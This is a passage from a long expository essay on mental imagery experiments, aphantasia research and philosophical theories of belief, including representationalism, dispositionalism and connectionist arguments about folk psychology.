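It is also hard to question a delusion without changing what the patient does. Therapists who question delusions ask patients to test them. A therapist might suggest that a patient disobey a minor order from a voice he hears and see what happens. If nothing happens, the patient has evidence that the voice is weak. A behaviourist would say that he disobeys again because he went unpunished the first time. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a patient who decides that the voice has let him off this once. He has gone unpunished too, but he still thinks the voice is powerful, and if his belief is what makes him obey, he will probably do as it says next time.

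## Imagery experiments and the role of instructions (1971 to the present)

Psychologists who study mental images usually get people to form an image by asking them to, so they have the same trouble as therapists in telling the effect of an inner state from the effect of their own words. But they have found several ways to separate the effect of the image from that of the request, and some of their results are clearer than any from the therapy trials.

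The modern work grew out of research on memory. In 1963 the Canadian psychologist Allan Paivio had students learn sixteen adjective-noun pairs. Crump Lab's textbook chapter *Mental Imagery* describes the design. Half of the nouns were concrete, as in "noisy trumpet", and half were abstract, as in "massive rebellion". The experimenter then read only the adjectives aloud, and the students wrote down the nouns. In one experiment, 120 students remembered an average of about 4.5 concrete nouns and 2 abstract ones.

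Perhaps "noisy" brought a picture of a trumpet to mind, and the students got the answer from the picture. Paivio considered this explanation but wrote that the idea of images as a middle step "may be unnecessary". People hear about noisy trumpets more often than about noisy gossip, so the adjective might bring back the noun by habit, as a stimulus-response theorist would expect. He proposed pairing adjectives and nouns at random to remove the effect of such habits. Concrete words kept their advantage in many later experiments, and by 1971 Paivio had a theory in which people store them twice, once as words and once as images.

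Random pairing controls for the habits, but trumpets and rebellions still differ in many ways besides how easy they are to picture. Crump Lab imagines a better experiment, with a drug that switches off all mental imagery. If people given the same words and instructions remembered "trumpet" no better than "rebellion" after taking the drug, the images must have been helping. This is the intervention test, but nobody has such a drug. In the 1970s psychologists tried to learn about images by timing people instead.

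### Turning blocks and crossing islands

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Shepard and Metzler showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object at different angles. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could.

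When the objects were the same, the time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between them. It was about one second when the objects faced the same way, and between four and six seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. On average, people seemed to turn the objects at about 60 degrees per second, so that roughly

t = 1 + θ/60,

where t is the time in seconds and θ the angle in degrees. An angle of 120 degrees would take about three seconds. It took no longer to match objects turned in depth than to match drawings turned on the page like the hand of a clock, although turning an object in depth changes the drawing much more.

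All the participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. They were asked only to decide whether the shapes matched, so the linear increase in response time with angle does not seem to come from following an instruction to rotate something.

Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, did use such an instruction. Eleven students memorised a map of an island with seven places on it, including a hut and a lake. They drew the places from memory until each was within 0.64 cm of its true position. In each trial they pictured the whole map, concentrated on one place and heard a word. If the word named another place on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived.

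The seven places form 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. The further apart two places were, the longer the speck took, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance and average time. (A correlation of 1 would put every point on a straight line.) Kosslyn's earlier work had left open whether longer distances took more time only because people passed more objects on the way. In a separate experiment with rows of letters, the researchers independently varied the distance and the number of letters in between, and found that longer distances and more letters each slowed people down.

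Another eleven students learned the island map but were not told to scan it. They concentrated on the first place, then decided as fast as they could whether the second was on the map. They answered faster than the scanning group, and the correlation between time and distance fell to 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance matters only when people consult an image. They argued that if the students had been going through a mental list that included the distances, distance should have mattered here too.

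A behaviourist could instead conclude that the instruction may have produced the effect of distance, since the effect vanished when the instruction changed but the map and place names stayed the same. The imaginary trial with heavy drinkers had four groups, but Kosslyn had the equivalent of only two: people who received the instruction and presumably formed an image, and people who did not receive it and presumably answered without one. The researchers also left out two students who said they had followed the imagery instructions less than 75 per cent of the time. This was sensible in a study of imagery, but these students might have shown what the instruction does by itself.

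The results from a third group make the behaviourist's reading less plausible. These students "zoomed in" on the first place until the rest of the island was out of view, and answered only when they could "see" the second place. Nobody mentioned scanning or a speck to them, but the correlation was still 0.89.

### What people know about seeing

Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist, had criticised explanations by mental pictures since 1973. *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn 2002) sets out his alternative in detail. He argues that when someone asks us to imagine seeing a thing, we use what we know about seeing to act as if we were seeing it. If we ask a man to imagine a full performance of the Minute Waltz and he says it took him five seconds, he hasn't done what we asked. Similarly, people know that it takes longer to look from the hut to a distant lake than to a nearby well, and they also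 take longer when they imagine doing it.

He calls this *tacit knowledge* because people can use it without being able to state it, as with Fodor's rules for tying shoes. It is knowledge of what things look like, not of how the brain works or what the experimenter hopes to find.

In Pylyshyn's clearest example, people imagine a yellow filter placed over a blue one. Many "see" green where the filters overlap, which is correct. But anyone can imagine purple there instead, so the green cannot come from the mechanism of imagery. People who don't know how filters combine generally get the colour wrong, and we would expect the colour in their images to change if we taught them.

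This suggests a general test. If a result depends on what people believe, it should change in a sensible way when their beliefs or their understanding of the task change. Pylyshyn calls such a result *cognitively penetrable*. A result that comes from the fixed machinery of the mind shouldn't change when people learn a new fact.

He and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning. They showed people a map with a light at each place, wired so that when one light came on, another went off. The participants then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new place lit up. The time they took did not depend on distance. In another study, people concentrated on one place on an imagined map, shifted their attention to a second, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. They had to attend to the second place to answer, but again the distance made no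 difference.

These results show that people can get from one side of an imagined map to the other without crossing the middle, so the distance effect is not an unavoidable consequence of consulting an image. Someone with a picture in his head might still sometimes scan across it and sometimes start again at a new spot.

Pylyshyn's objection resembles the second half of the physiology-or-instruction dilemma, because it attributes the timing to the experimenter's instructions. But an experimenter who says "scan to the lake" does not tell the student how far away the lake is or how long to wait before pressing the button, so the student has to supply both. Response times had a correlation of 0.97 with distance across 21 distances, so something in the students must have preserved those distances fairly accurately after the experimenter took the map away. A student who remembered the lake as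 being next to the hut would have pressed the button sooner after hearing the same words.

So tacit knowledge is a causal intermediary, and teaching someone about filters comes close to the intervention test. The teaching adds a stimulus, but the question about the filters stays the same, and the answer changes because of what the person now knows. Pylyshyn and Kosslyn agreed that something inside the person produces the timing, but disagreed about whether it is more like a picture or a description. Pylyshyn started by assuming that imagining uses the same kind of mental representation as any other reasoning, and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that he did not really believe this, but thought that nobody had yet clearly explained the difference.

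Pylyshyn's explanation is hard to refute. People take longer to say whether an imagined mouse has whiskers if they imagine it as tiny. According to Pylyshyn, they know that small details are hard to see, and so leave them out. If an experiment had found the opposite, he would have suspected that the participants had misunderstood the instructions. He makes a similar complaint against the picture theory. When imagining means pretending to see, he argues, we should expect the results to match seeing. If he is right, many of the timing experiments could never have settled the dispute.

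Pylyshyn conceded that tacit knowledge does not straightforwardly explain mental rotation, a result he called "robust and probably not cognitively penetrable". He still denied that anyone turns a rigid picture in the mind. Researchers who tracked eye movements found that people looked back and forth between the two drawings and checked particular features. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, the apparent speed of turning depended on how complicated the figure was and how hard it was to compare the figures afterwards. He thought the mind might work out a large turn as a series of small ones because it cannot handle the whole turn in a single step. Response time would then rise in a straight line with the angle, whether the object was stored as a picture or as a description.

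### Scanning without instructions

If people scan images only because an experimenter has asked them to, the distance effect should disappear when nobody asks. Finke and Pinker (1983), in *Directional scanning of remembered visual patterns*, showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, and showed them an arrow. Participants had to say whether the arrow pointed at any of the dots. The further the arrow was from the dot, the longer they took to say yes, and almost all reported scanning a mental image.

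Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, and said only that it was about visual memory. The instructions did not mention images, scanning or movement. For distances from 1.5 to 12 cm, the average time in milliseconds was close to

t = 1011 + 19.4d,

where d is the distance in centimetres. The correlation was 0.96. These students seem to have scanned an image that nobody had told them to form, and so belong in one of the two groups missing from Kosslyn's experiment.

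The distance effect also depended on when people learned where the arrow would appear, although the question stayed the same. In the 1983 experiments, when they learned this early enough, they took the same time for every distance. Pinker and colleagues suggest that they used the warning to work out the direction of each dot from that spot, so they only had to compare the arrow with these directions. This is a problem for the idea that the participants were acting out what they thought scanning should look like, because they apparently scanned when it helped them to answer and stopped when they had a quicker method.

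When the arrow's tip was right on top of where a dot had been, people were slower than the equation predicts and made more mistakes. They missed 37 per cent of these dots, compared with about 8 per cent of those between 3 and 12 cm away. Pinker and his colleagues attribute this to small errors of memory. If someone remembers a nearby dot as a few millimetres to one side of its true position, the arrow will seem to miss it, but the same error hardly matters for a dot farther away.

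They then described the experiment to 48 other students and had them guess the results. The students correctly guessed that response times would rise with distance. But they did not foresee the slow responses when the arrow and dot coincided, and they thought mistakes would become more common as the distance grew. So the people in the real experiment had not simply produced the results that students expect.

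Pylyshyn replied to an earlier version of this argument that the odd result at the shortest distance probably had its own cause, such as objects crowding each other, and that the researchers had not predicted it either. For the rest of the range, the students' guesses were right. This is a reasonable point about the shortest distance, but it doesn't explain why people who were trying to answer quickly would slow themselves down to imitate a kind of looking that nobody had mentioned.

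Pylyshyn had also objected to experiments in which people scan across something they can see, such as the blank card on which the arrow appears, because the real distances on the card might account for the timing. Pinker and his colleagues therefore had sixteen students memorise three dots and then close their eyes. A recorded voice gave each arrow's position as a pair of coordinates and its direction as an hour on a clock face. The students found this very hard, missing 24 per cent of the arrows that pointed at a dot and taking about six seconds to answer. Times rose over the three longest distances, but the shortest distance took longer than either of the two in the middle. With only four distances, this is weak evidence of scanning.

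Participants can also pick up hints from the experimenter. In 1983 the American psychologist Margaret Intons-Peterson gave the students who ran her experiments different expectations about whether people would do better with imagined figures or real ones, and the results tended to match those expectations. This was a serious warning for anyone comparing imagery with perception. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* points out, longer distances still took longer to scan in her data, whatever the experimenters expected.

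Borst and Kosslyn (2008) raised another difficulty for Pylyshyn when they found that the speeds at which people scanned things they could see correlated highly with the speeds at which they scanned mental images. If people were only imitating what they know about seeing, those who scan quickly would have to know that they do and imitate their own speed. That is possible, since tacit knowledge might include a sense of one's own speed, but a simpler explanation is that both tasks use some of the same mechanisms.

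### A picture in the brain?

Kosslyn compared a mental image to an array in a computer, and did not think the brain contained a literal map of an island. An array is a grid of numbered cells in which a program can store a drawing point by point. The cells may be scattered across the computer's memory, but the program treats some as neighbours and others as far apart. Kosslyn called this a *functional space*.

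Pylyshyn argued that a functional space explains nothing. A program can go from any cell of an array to any other in one step. To make it take longer over longer distances, the programmer has to add a rule making it pass through the cells in between. That rule would then explain the timing, and the programmer could just as well have left it out. Pylyshyn thought the layout itself could explain why distant places take longer to reach only if it were real, so that a larger distance on the map was a larger distance in the brain.

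The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is a candidate for such a layout. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so their activity forms a distorted map of what the person is looking at. Ryle had set aside the "wires and pulleys" of imagining, but from the 1990s researchers could look for these mechanisms with brain scanners. *On Picturing a Candle* (MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A volunteer lies in the scanner, hears a word such as "candle", and pictures the object until the next word. Activity increases in frontal and parietal regions, which direct attention; in temporal regions, which store what objects look like; and in some visual areas at the back of the brain.

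Scans like these do not separate the effects of the image from those of the instruction. In one study that MacKisack and colleagues mention, volunteers pictured the objects when they heard concrete nouns and just listened when they heard abstract ones. The two conditions therefore differed in words and instructions as well as, presumably, in images. Activity in the visual cortex might also accompany imagining without contributing to it.

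In 1999 Kosslyn and his colleagues interfered with this activity. Five people memorised a display of four sets of stripes, then closed their eyes and compared two of the sets, saying for instance which had the longer stripes. Beforehand, the researchers had held a magnetic coil against the back of each person's head and given one pulse a second for ten minutes, which temporarily makes the cells underneath less responsive. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the coil turned so that the pulses missed the brain. All five people answered more slowly after the real pulses, both when they imagined the stripes and when they could see them.

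This is much closer to the intervention test than any of the timing experiments. The researchers kept the stripes and the questions the same with both kinds of pulse, and intervened on the brain processes involved in answering. But five people is a very small sample, and pulses aimed at one area also affect its neighbours. Some patients whose primary visual cortex has been destroyed still report vivid images, so imagining may not always depend on it. The slowing also shows only that this part of the brain helped people to answer, not that the information they used was in the form of a picture.

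A behaviourist will say that this experiment is physiology, and so belongs to the first half of the dilemma. It is physiology, but the researchers used a theory of imagery to choose where to aim the coil. The theory predicted that comparing remembered stripes with closed eyes would depend on some of the same cells as looking at them, which nobody could have worked out from the instruction.

### People who cannot picture a candle

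In 1880 Francis Galton asked a hundred men, many of them scientists, to call to mind their breakfast table and describe the image. Some described it as bright and complete, while others said they saw nothing. Such answers are hard to interpret, because people may use different words for the same experience. When 118 students at Vassar College answered a much longer questionnaire in 1902, all of them claimed to have images.

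According to Crump Lab, the subject revived in 2010, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described a patient who had lost the ability to visualise. Several readers wrote to say they had never had that ability. In 2015 Zeman named the reported absence of voluntary imagery *aphantasia*. By 2020 about 14,000 people had contacted his group to report either aphantasia or unusually vivid images.

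People with aphantasia are the other group missing from Kosslyn's experiment. They hear and understand the same instruction as everyone else and try to follow it, but report that no image comes. They should behave like other people if the instruction alone causes the behaviour, but differently if the image is also a cause.

People's own reports would be a poor basis for such a comparison, so researchers looked for effects that are hard to fake. One such effect occurs in *binocular rivalry*. If the left eye sees green vertical stripes and the right eye sees red horizontal ones, most people see one pattern and after a while the other, rather than a mixture. In 2008 Joel Pearson and two colleagues found that people who had just imagined one of the patterns for a few seconds were more likely to see that pattern first. The effect was weaker if the researchers lit up the background while people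 were imagining, as we might expect if the light interferes with a visual process.

Rebecca Keogh and Pearson gave this test to fifteen people with aphantasia in 2018. Trying to imagine the red pattern made them no more likely to see red, and as a group they scored close to chance. A participant could cheat by always naming the pattern he had tried to imagine, so the researchers included trials showing a fixed mixture of both patterns, which an honest observer should report as a mixture. Keogh and Pearson got the same result with a new group in 2024.

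Pupil size provides similar evidence. Pupils shrink in bright light, and most people's also shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues, including Keogh and Pearson, showed people bright or dark triangles and then had them imagine what they had just seen. In people with ordinary imagery, the pupils were smaller when the imagined triangles were bright. In eighteen people with aphantasia, imagined brightness made no difference, although their pupils reacted normally to real light. Their pupils also widened more when they tried to imagine four triangles than when they tried to imagine one. Since pupils typically widen with mental effort, this suggests that they were trying to form the images.

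A third measure is skin conductance, which rises when fear makes people sweat. In a 2021 study by Marcus Wicken, Keogh and Pearson, people sat in a dark room and read frightening stories, such as one about a shark attack. Skin conductance rose in people with ordinary imagery but stayed almost flat in 22 people with aphantasia. Both groups reacted similarly to frightening photographs, so the people with aphantasia were not simply hard to frighten.

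These results are difficult to explain by either instructions or tacit knowledge. Both groups had the same instructions. A person with aphantasia has just seen the bright triangle, knows that it was bright and what a bright triangle looks like, and understands a story about a shark as well as anyone else. Pylyshyn could answer that such people have the knowledge but cannot use it to simulate seeing. That may be right, but then the simulation involves something more than the knowledge, and a theory of imagery has to explain what that is.

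But the experimenters did not assign aphantasia at random, so people who have it may differ from others in more than their imagery. Weak feedback from thought to sight in the visual system, for example, might prevent both images and the pupil response, even if images don't cause the response in anyone. In 2020 Keogh and Pearson, with Johanna Bergmann, tried to change imagery directly by passing a weak electric current through the visual cortex. When the current made the cells there less excitable, imagining a pattern had a stronger effect on which pattern people saw in the rivalry test. The groups were small, but the experiment changed the effect of imagery within the same people while the instruction stayed the same.

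### Rotation without images

People with aphantasia do surprisingly well at the classic imagery tasks. Zeman's patient was slow but accurate at judging whether two block figures matched. His response times did not show the usual rise with the angle between the figures, which suggests that he was using another method.

People with lifelong aphantasia may use another method and still produce the straight-line relation between response time and angle. In 2024 Kay, Keogh and Pearson gave a large group of them two rotation tasks, one using block figures like Shepard and Metzler's and the other using drawings of a human figure. The group with aphantasia was slower than people with ordinary imagery but made fewer mistakes. In both groups, times and mistakes increased with the angle. People with ordinary imagery mostly said they turned the whole object in their minds, while those with aphantasia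 more often described comparing it part by part.

So Shepard and Metzler's straight line is not good evidence that someone is turning a visible image. Pylyshyn's explanation, that the mind works through large turns in small steps, fits the results better. But the fact that some people do the task without images doesn't show that images do nothing for people who have them. The people with ordinary imagery were faster, and their images may be the reason.

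Memory for places also survives without images. In 2021 Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues showed photographs of rooms to 61 people with aphantasia and 52 others, then had them draw the rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but put them in the right places and at about the right size. They were also less likely to add objects that weren't in the photographs. They did as well as the others when copying the photographs, so the difference was in memory, not drawing ability. If they can remember a layout this well, they could probably judge distances on Kosslyn's island without picturing it.

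People don't need a mental image, then, to remember where things are or to work out whether two shapes match. Images seem to matter more when a task depends on bodily responses that seeing would cause, such as narrowed pupils or sweating, and when people have to recall colours and objects they did not put into words. Paivio's task could belong to either group. Graham and Griffin, in *Theories, explanation and mental imagery*, point out that if images explain why people remember "trumpet" better than "rebellion", people with aphantasia should not show this difference.

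### Patterns that nobody sees

All of this assumes that people who report no images have none, which recent brain scans make less certain. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people while they tried to imagine striped patterns. A computer program learned from activity in the primary visual cortex to identify which pattern each person was trying to imagine, and did so equally well for people with and without aphantasia.

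But the activity differed between the two groups. A program that had learned to recognise from brain activity which patterns people were looking at could also recognise which patterns they were imagining if they had ordinary imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. Seeing something on the left normally produces activity in the right half of the visual cortex, but when people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern on the left, the activity that distinguished the pattern was in the left half.

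A few months earlier, Giulia Cabbai and colleagues (2024) had found something different. They played blindfolded people sounds such as traffic or birdsong. In people with aphantasia, the researchers could identify the sound from activity in the primary visual cortex when the participants merely listened, although they reported no images, but not when they tried to picture what they heard. The two studies used different tasks, and it may be easier to hold on to a simple pattern of stripes than to a scene. But both found information about the imagined or suggested thing in the visual cortex of people who experienced nothing visual.

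Jianghao Liu, Paolo Bartolomeo and colleagues compared ten people with aphantasia and ten without in a 2025 study that used a more powerful scanner. The tasks involved object shapes, object colours, faces, written words and places on a map. Both groups used similar visual areas, including one in the left temporal lobe that was active in every kind of imagery task. In people with aphantasia, activity in this area was less closely tied to activity in frontal and parietal regions. The researchers think that a visual experience, whether of a real thing or an imagined one, depends on these regions working together.

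Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people with aphantasia have unconscious images. Others reply that images must be experienced. The two sides can agree about the scans, since they differ over whether "image" means the experience or the stored visual information. The choice matters for rotation tasks, because someone who matches block figures without any visual experience does so without an image in the first sense, but perhaps with one in the second.

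The scans do not show whether this hidden information has any effect. To find out, researchers could repeat Kosslyn's experiment on people with aphantasia, using magnetic pulses to disturb their visual cortex while they compare remembered stripes. If they slow down as his five participants did, activity in the visual cortex is helping them to answer, even though they have no mental image.

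## Theories of belief since 1981: inner state, pattern or error

To disturb a mental image, a researcher can aim a magnetic coil at the back of the head. Nobody knows where to aim one to remove the belief that it will rain, or whether anything in the brain corresponds to that belief alone. Philosophers have disagreed since about 1980 over how much this matters. If a belief has to be a separate state of the person to cause anything, there may be no beliefs. If it can be something looser, such as a pattern in what the person does, it is less clear how it could be an intermediate cause of behaviour.

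### Alice's two errands

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that in everyday explanations we assume that a belief has a content, for example that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and that it helps to cause other beliefs and actions because it has that content. They think we also assume that each belief is separate from the person's other beliefs, so that someone could wake from a nap having forgotten where the keys are and nothing else. They call these assumptions *propositional modularity*.

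In their main example, Alice wants to send some email and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either reason would be enough to make her go to the office, and she goes. Most of us would accept that she may have gone for only one of these reasons, and that which one it was is a question of fact. Perhaps her wish to send email played no part in her going, although she had it at the time.

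Davidson had used cases like this to argue that reasons are causes. Ramsey and his colleagues add that if Alice had not wanted to see her assistant, she might have gone anyway, to send her email. This is a problem for a simple version of the intervention test. Suppose she in fact went only to see her assistant. If we remove that wish, she still goes, because she now acts on her wish to send email, so the first wish seems to have had no effect. To get the right answer, we have to keep the wish to send email idle, as it actually was, while removing the wish to see her assistant. Then she stays at home. But we can do this only if the two wishes are separate states, each of which can be active while the other is idle.

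We normally assume that there is a fact about which of a person's beliefs led to a conclusion. For example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

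### Dogs have fur

Older computer models of memory gave each fact its own entry, which a programmer could delete without touching the others. In the 1980s, psychologists became interested in *connectionist* models, or neural networks, which need not work like this. Such a network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, called weights. Ramsey and colleagues built a small one. It had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each hidden unit computes its value h from the inputs x₁ to x₁₆ by a formula of this kind:

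h = s(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₁₆x₁₆)

The w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and s squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases.

They gave the network sixteen sentences, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". Eight inputs coded the animal and eight coded the feature. A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training list.

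Because of the coding, no part of the network holds "Dogs have fur" on its own. The seventh input is 1 whenever the sentence is about dogs, so a change to one of its weights affects the calculation for all six sentences about dogs. The first input is 1 for every sentence, so a change to one of its weights affects them all. Ramsey and his colleagues also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and nobody could point to the part that held the extra fact. Both networks have the information that dogs have fur, but their weights have nothing in common that a connectionist could use to define a class of networks with that information.

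They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, then nothing in us is separate enough to be a belief, and beliefs, like phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off), do not exist. They do not claim that human memory does work this way, and they point out that someone who is sure beliefs exist can use the same argument to reject the model.

One reply is that the belief is the pattern of four hidden values that the network produces when it receives the sentence. Ramsey and his colleagues answer that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. Another possible reply is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and his colleagues object that such a disposition cannot be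 active on one occasion and idle on another, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel can.

The network may instead hold the facts separately, but in a code that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet a user can still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and his colleagues concede that discovering such a code would seriously damage their argument, but think it is up to their critics to find one.

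In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) thinks that the argument fails even if the network has no hidden code. A representation of a proposition may have effects even if no distinct part of the network carries it, just as a traffic jam spread over two miles of road can make people late. Egan also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one could add or delete a single fact even though the network stored it in a distributed way. So whether representations are separate depends on whether we can change them independently, not on where they are stored.

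This answers the point about Henry's keys better than the point about Clouseau. Deleting one fact shows that the network had it, but not whether the network was using it on a given occasion. The little network is a poor test of the Clouseau point, however, because it takes in a sentence and gives a verdict in one pass, without reasoning from one fact to another. Since it doesn't use premises, we should not expect to find out which of two premises it relied on.

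Egan argues more generally that beliefs may be separate causes in everyday psychology without being separate items in a theory of the brain. In the same way, a geneticist can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemicals that make up the gene do not form a unit that matters in biochemistry. (The example is a poor one, since biochemists had traced the disease to one altered amino acid in the 1950s, but her point doesn't depend on it.) She notes that by six or seven, children explain what other people do by their beliefs and desires, yet show no sign of having opinions about how brains store information. On her view, people who say "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" mean that some inner state of the woman caused her to quit. They use "because" in the same sense as in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded", and make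 no claim about what the inner state is like inside.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor thought that the inner states behind beliefs are like sentences. On his view, to believe that tigers have stripes is to have a sentence with that meaning, in a *language of thought*, playing a certain role in one's mental processes. Philosophers often say that a sentence playing this role is in the "belief box". If the same sentence plays a different role, the person hopes or doubts that tigers have stripes. Fodor's view is the main version of *representationalism*, the theory that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation of it.

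On this theory, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part, which explains why someone who can think about tigers and about being orange can combine the two. The theory also accounts for the cases of Alice and Clouseau, since a process can use one sentence without using another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, add evidence from experiments. In a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s, people who had to pick out spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the same cards described as neither diamonds nor hearts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the representation, since the second group has to convert "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting.

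This is probably right, but the two groups also heard different instructions, so a behaviourist could attribute the difference to the wording. It would be better to compare people who all heard the clumsy instruction. Some would surely notice that it means "black cards", and if those people sped up, the wording could not be the reason.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment that Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent a long time turning knobs to no purpose, then agreed to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Some were paid one dollar and others twenty. Those paid one dollar later said they had enjoyed the task more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger rewards produced more liking. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but lying for one dollar gave people evidence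 that they were bad, which conflicted with their belief that they were good. These people resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Even if this explanation is correct, it shows only that beliefs interact according to what they mean, not that they are sentences.

Representationalism has more trouble with beliefs that nobody has put into words. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127. It seems unlikely that she has stored a sentence for each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that she has stored some of these beliefs and can infer the rest, and that psychologists could tell which are which by timing her answers, since inference usually takes longer. The proposal is reasonable, although they admit that people can also be slow to retrieve something they have stored, such as an old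 password.

The reply has difficulty with beliefs that a person has never stored as sentences. The woman with the umbrella would have left it at home if she had thought it was made of sugar. She takes it partly because she believes, in the ordinary sense, that it won't dissolve, but she has probably never stored a sentence about this. Egan says that Fodor and others who share his view treat such beliefs as dispositions, and have not explained how these dispositions come to take part in a person's thinking.

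For a representationalist, "because she believed it" is a causal claim in the fullest sense. Ryle's charge fits this theory best, because it takes a word that we apply to people based on what they say and do, and uses it to name something inside them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer that they are offering a scientific hypothesis, not an analysis of the word. They accept that their theory often conflicts with ordinary judgements about who believes what. Mandelbaum, for example, holds that a person who hears "Dogs are made of paper" believes it for a while, even as he rejects it as absurd, because his mind stores the sentence before checking it. Ryle could fairly reply that, whatever this hypothesis is about, it isn't what people were talking about when they said that the skater believed the ice was thin.

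### Half believing

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel revives Ryle's theory in a broader form. He agrees that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. Someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will go there if she wants a Manhattan, and will be disappointed to find only rye. Geach and Chisholm objected to definitions of belief that avoid mental words, but their objection does not apply to Schwitzgebel's account because he uses such words freely.

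This *dispositionalism* works best for people who half believe something. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she is uneasy when he comes home late with red eyes, and she tells her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes that he smokes it. She has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others, just as someone who is talkative at work but avoids parties may be only somewhat extraverted. Once we have described her dispositions, he thinks, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes. A representationalist seems to have to say that the sentence is either in her belief box or not.

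Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the belief may be in one box and not in another, because people keep their beliefs in several separate stores, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He had presumably never brought all three beliefs together. The mother may likewise use one belief when she speaks to other people and another when she hears the front door.

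Another of Schwitzgebel's cases favours their side. A man reads an email saying a bridge is closed, drives towards it the next morning, and remembers the email only as he approaches. While he was driving towards the bridge, he had few of the dispositions of someone who believes it is closed. But nobody told him again, so something in him must have kept the information overnight, as something in Tolman's rats lasted from day 10 to day 12. Schwitzgebel doesn't deny this, but he would say that the man had a representation that the bridge was closed without fully believing it.

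The view that beliefs are dispositions has a harder time explaining what beliefs do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition, like the brittleness of Ryle's glass, causes nothing by itself, and that whatever underlies it does the causing. If that is a brain state, they say, it will differ from person to person, and we could not explain why beliefs have such regular effects. If it is a mental representation, they conclude that the representationalists were right.

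The first half of this argument would also count against their own theory. The sentences in that theory must also consist of different brain states in different people, yet they do not think this stops the sentences from having regular effects. Still, Schwitzgebel's "because she believed it" is a modest causal claim, like "he accepted the invitation because he is an extravert". It places the action in a pattern and implies that something in the person produces the pattern, without saying what. Ryle might have objected to that implication, but not to the rest.

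Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, counts this modesty as an advantage. He accuses representationalists of treating a "cartoon sketch of the mind" as if it were real, and complains that they cannot say which representations lie behind any particular action. This is a fair complaint about the present state of the evidence. But if Alice had two reasons and acted on one, we couldn't tell which one from a description of her dispositions either.

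### Bar codes and gliders

Dennett first defended his theory in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The *intentional stance* is his name for the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He holds that a person or machine has beliefs if this strategy works well on it. Critics thought this made belief a useful fiction, and he had given them some reason to think so. In an early passage reproduced in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he wrote that we can decide whether to treat a computer this way without asking whether it "really has beliefs". For a time he also called his view "instrumentalism", a label he later described as "a tactical error", according to Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*.

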